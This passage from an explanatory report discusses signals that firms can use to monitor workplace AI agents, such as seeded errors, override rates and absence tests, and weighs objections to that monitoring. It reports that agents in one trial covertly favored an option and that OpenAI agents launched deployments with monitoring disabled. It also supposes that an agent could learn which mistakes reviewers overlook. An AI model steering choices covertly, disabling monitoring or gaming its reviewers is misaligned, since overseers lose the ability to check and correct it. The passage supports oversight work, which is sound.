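| Catch rate on seeded errors | Experiments with managers and with software testers | Airport screening, clinical laboratories |
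| Overrides by size of stake | Logs count rejections and interruptions, but not by stake | Studies of clinicians who receive repeated computer alerts |
| First option taken | A trial in which agents covertly favored an option | Borrowed from research on how people choose from lists |
| Permissions held and used | Logs count standing permission rules | Routine security reviews of accounts |
| Scope changes the agent proposed | Apparently untested | Case reports such as San Francisco's |
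| Procedures only the agent can explain | Apparently untested | Planning for the departure of key staff |
| Betweenness | Apparently untested on workplace agents | Network studies of employees |
| Moves to other channels | Interviews at Google, with no counts | Few direct precedents |
| Absence test | Diaries of 10 chatbot users, call-center outages | Mandatory leave in banks |

Even the seeded-error experiments only partly tested the signal, because they did not follow an agent over months to see whether a falling catch rate comes before a loss of control over decisions. The thresholds for all these signals are therefore guesswork, and a firm will learn more from its own trend than from comparing itself with others.

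### Objections to monitoring

A useful agent and a dominant one can produce the same records, because people rarely override either, accept its first suggestion and miss it when it is gone. A firm should therefore measure the agent's accuracy separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects in AI-generated work, how severe they are, how long they took to surface and whether a person had reviewed the work. If serious payment mistakes surface after three months instead of three days, the firm's reviews are not working, however good the agent usually is. The firm has to check random samples for defects, because a fall in complaints may only mean that fewer people are checking.

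A useful agent does have influence, so this does not remove the ambiguity. But the firm can find out whether it would notice if the agent's advice got worse, and whether its staff could then manage without it.

People can also game the measures. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals are vulnerable to this. A manager whose bonus depends on her override rate can reject a few harmless recommendations each week. A firm can limit this by using the signals to decide where to investigate rather than to grade people, and by changing which errors it plants.

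An agent trained to win approval could also distort the measures by learning which mistakes reviewers overlook. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, an idea they present as new. Shariff wants business, technical and governance staff to independently confirm any score of how authority works in practice before anyone uses it. This would make it harder for one department to make its own results look better than they are, but would not help if all three groups relied on the same faulty log.

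Monitoring an agent's influence also means monitoring staff, including how long a manager spends on each memo, which errors she misses and which colleagues she writes to. Mitchell and colleagues call such measures a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest that a missed planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. A firm could also report results only for whole teams, although in a team of six everyone may guess who missed what. Network maps and counts of hidden messages are the most intrusive measures, and they may fail if people respond by moving their conversations off the company's systems. A firm could reasonably start with planted errors and an absence test, which require much less information about private conversations.

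In large firms, the monitors may be agents too. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Such monitors may miss the same problems the agents miss, as Claudius's AI manager did. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent records. But they write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review the flagged records.

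Most of the signals in this section can be measured without an AI's judgment. An ordinary program can count overrides and unused permissions, or calculate betweenness, from logs that the agent cannot edit. Seeded errors test the automated monitor and the human reviewer together, and an absence test needs no monitor.

Someone has to respond to a warning signal in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that. An invoice agent could pay a whole batch of invoices in that time.
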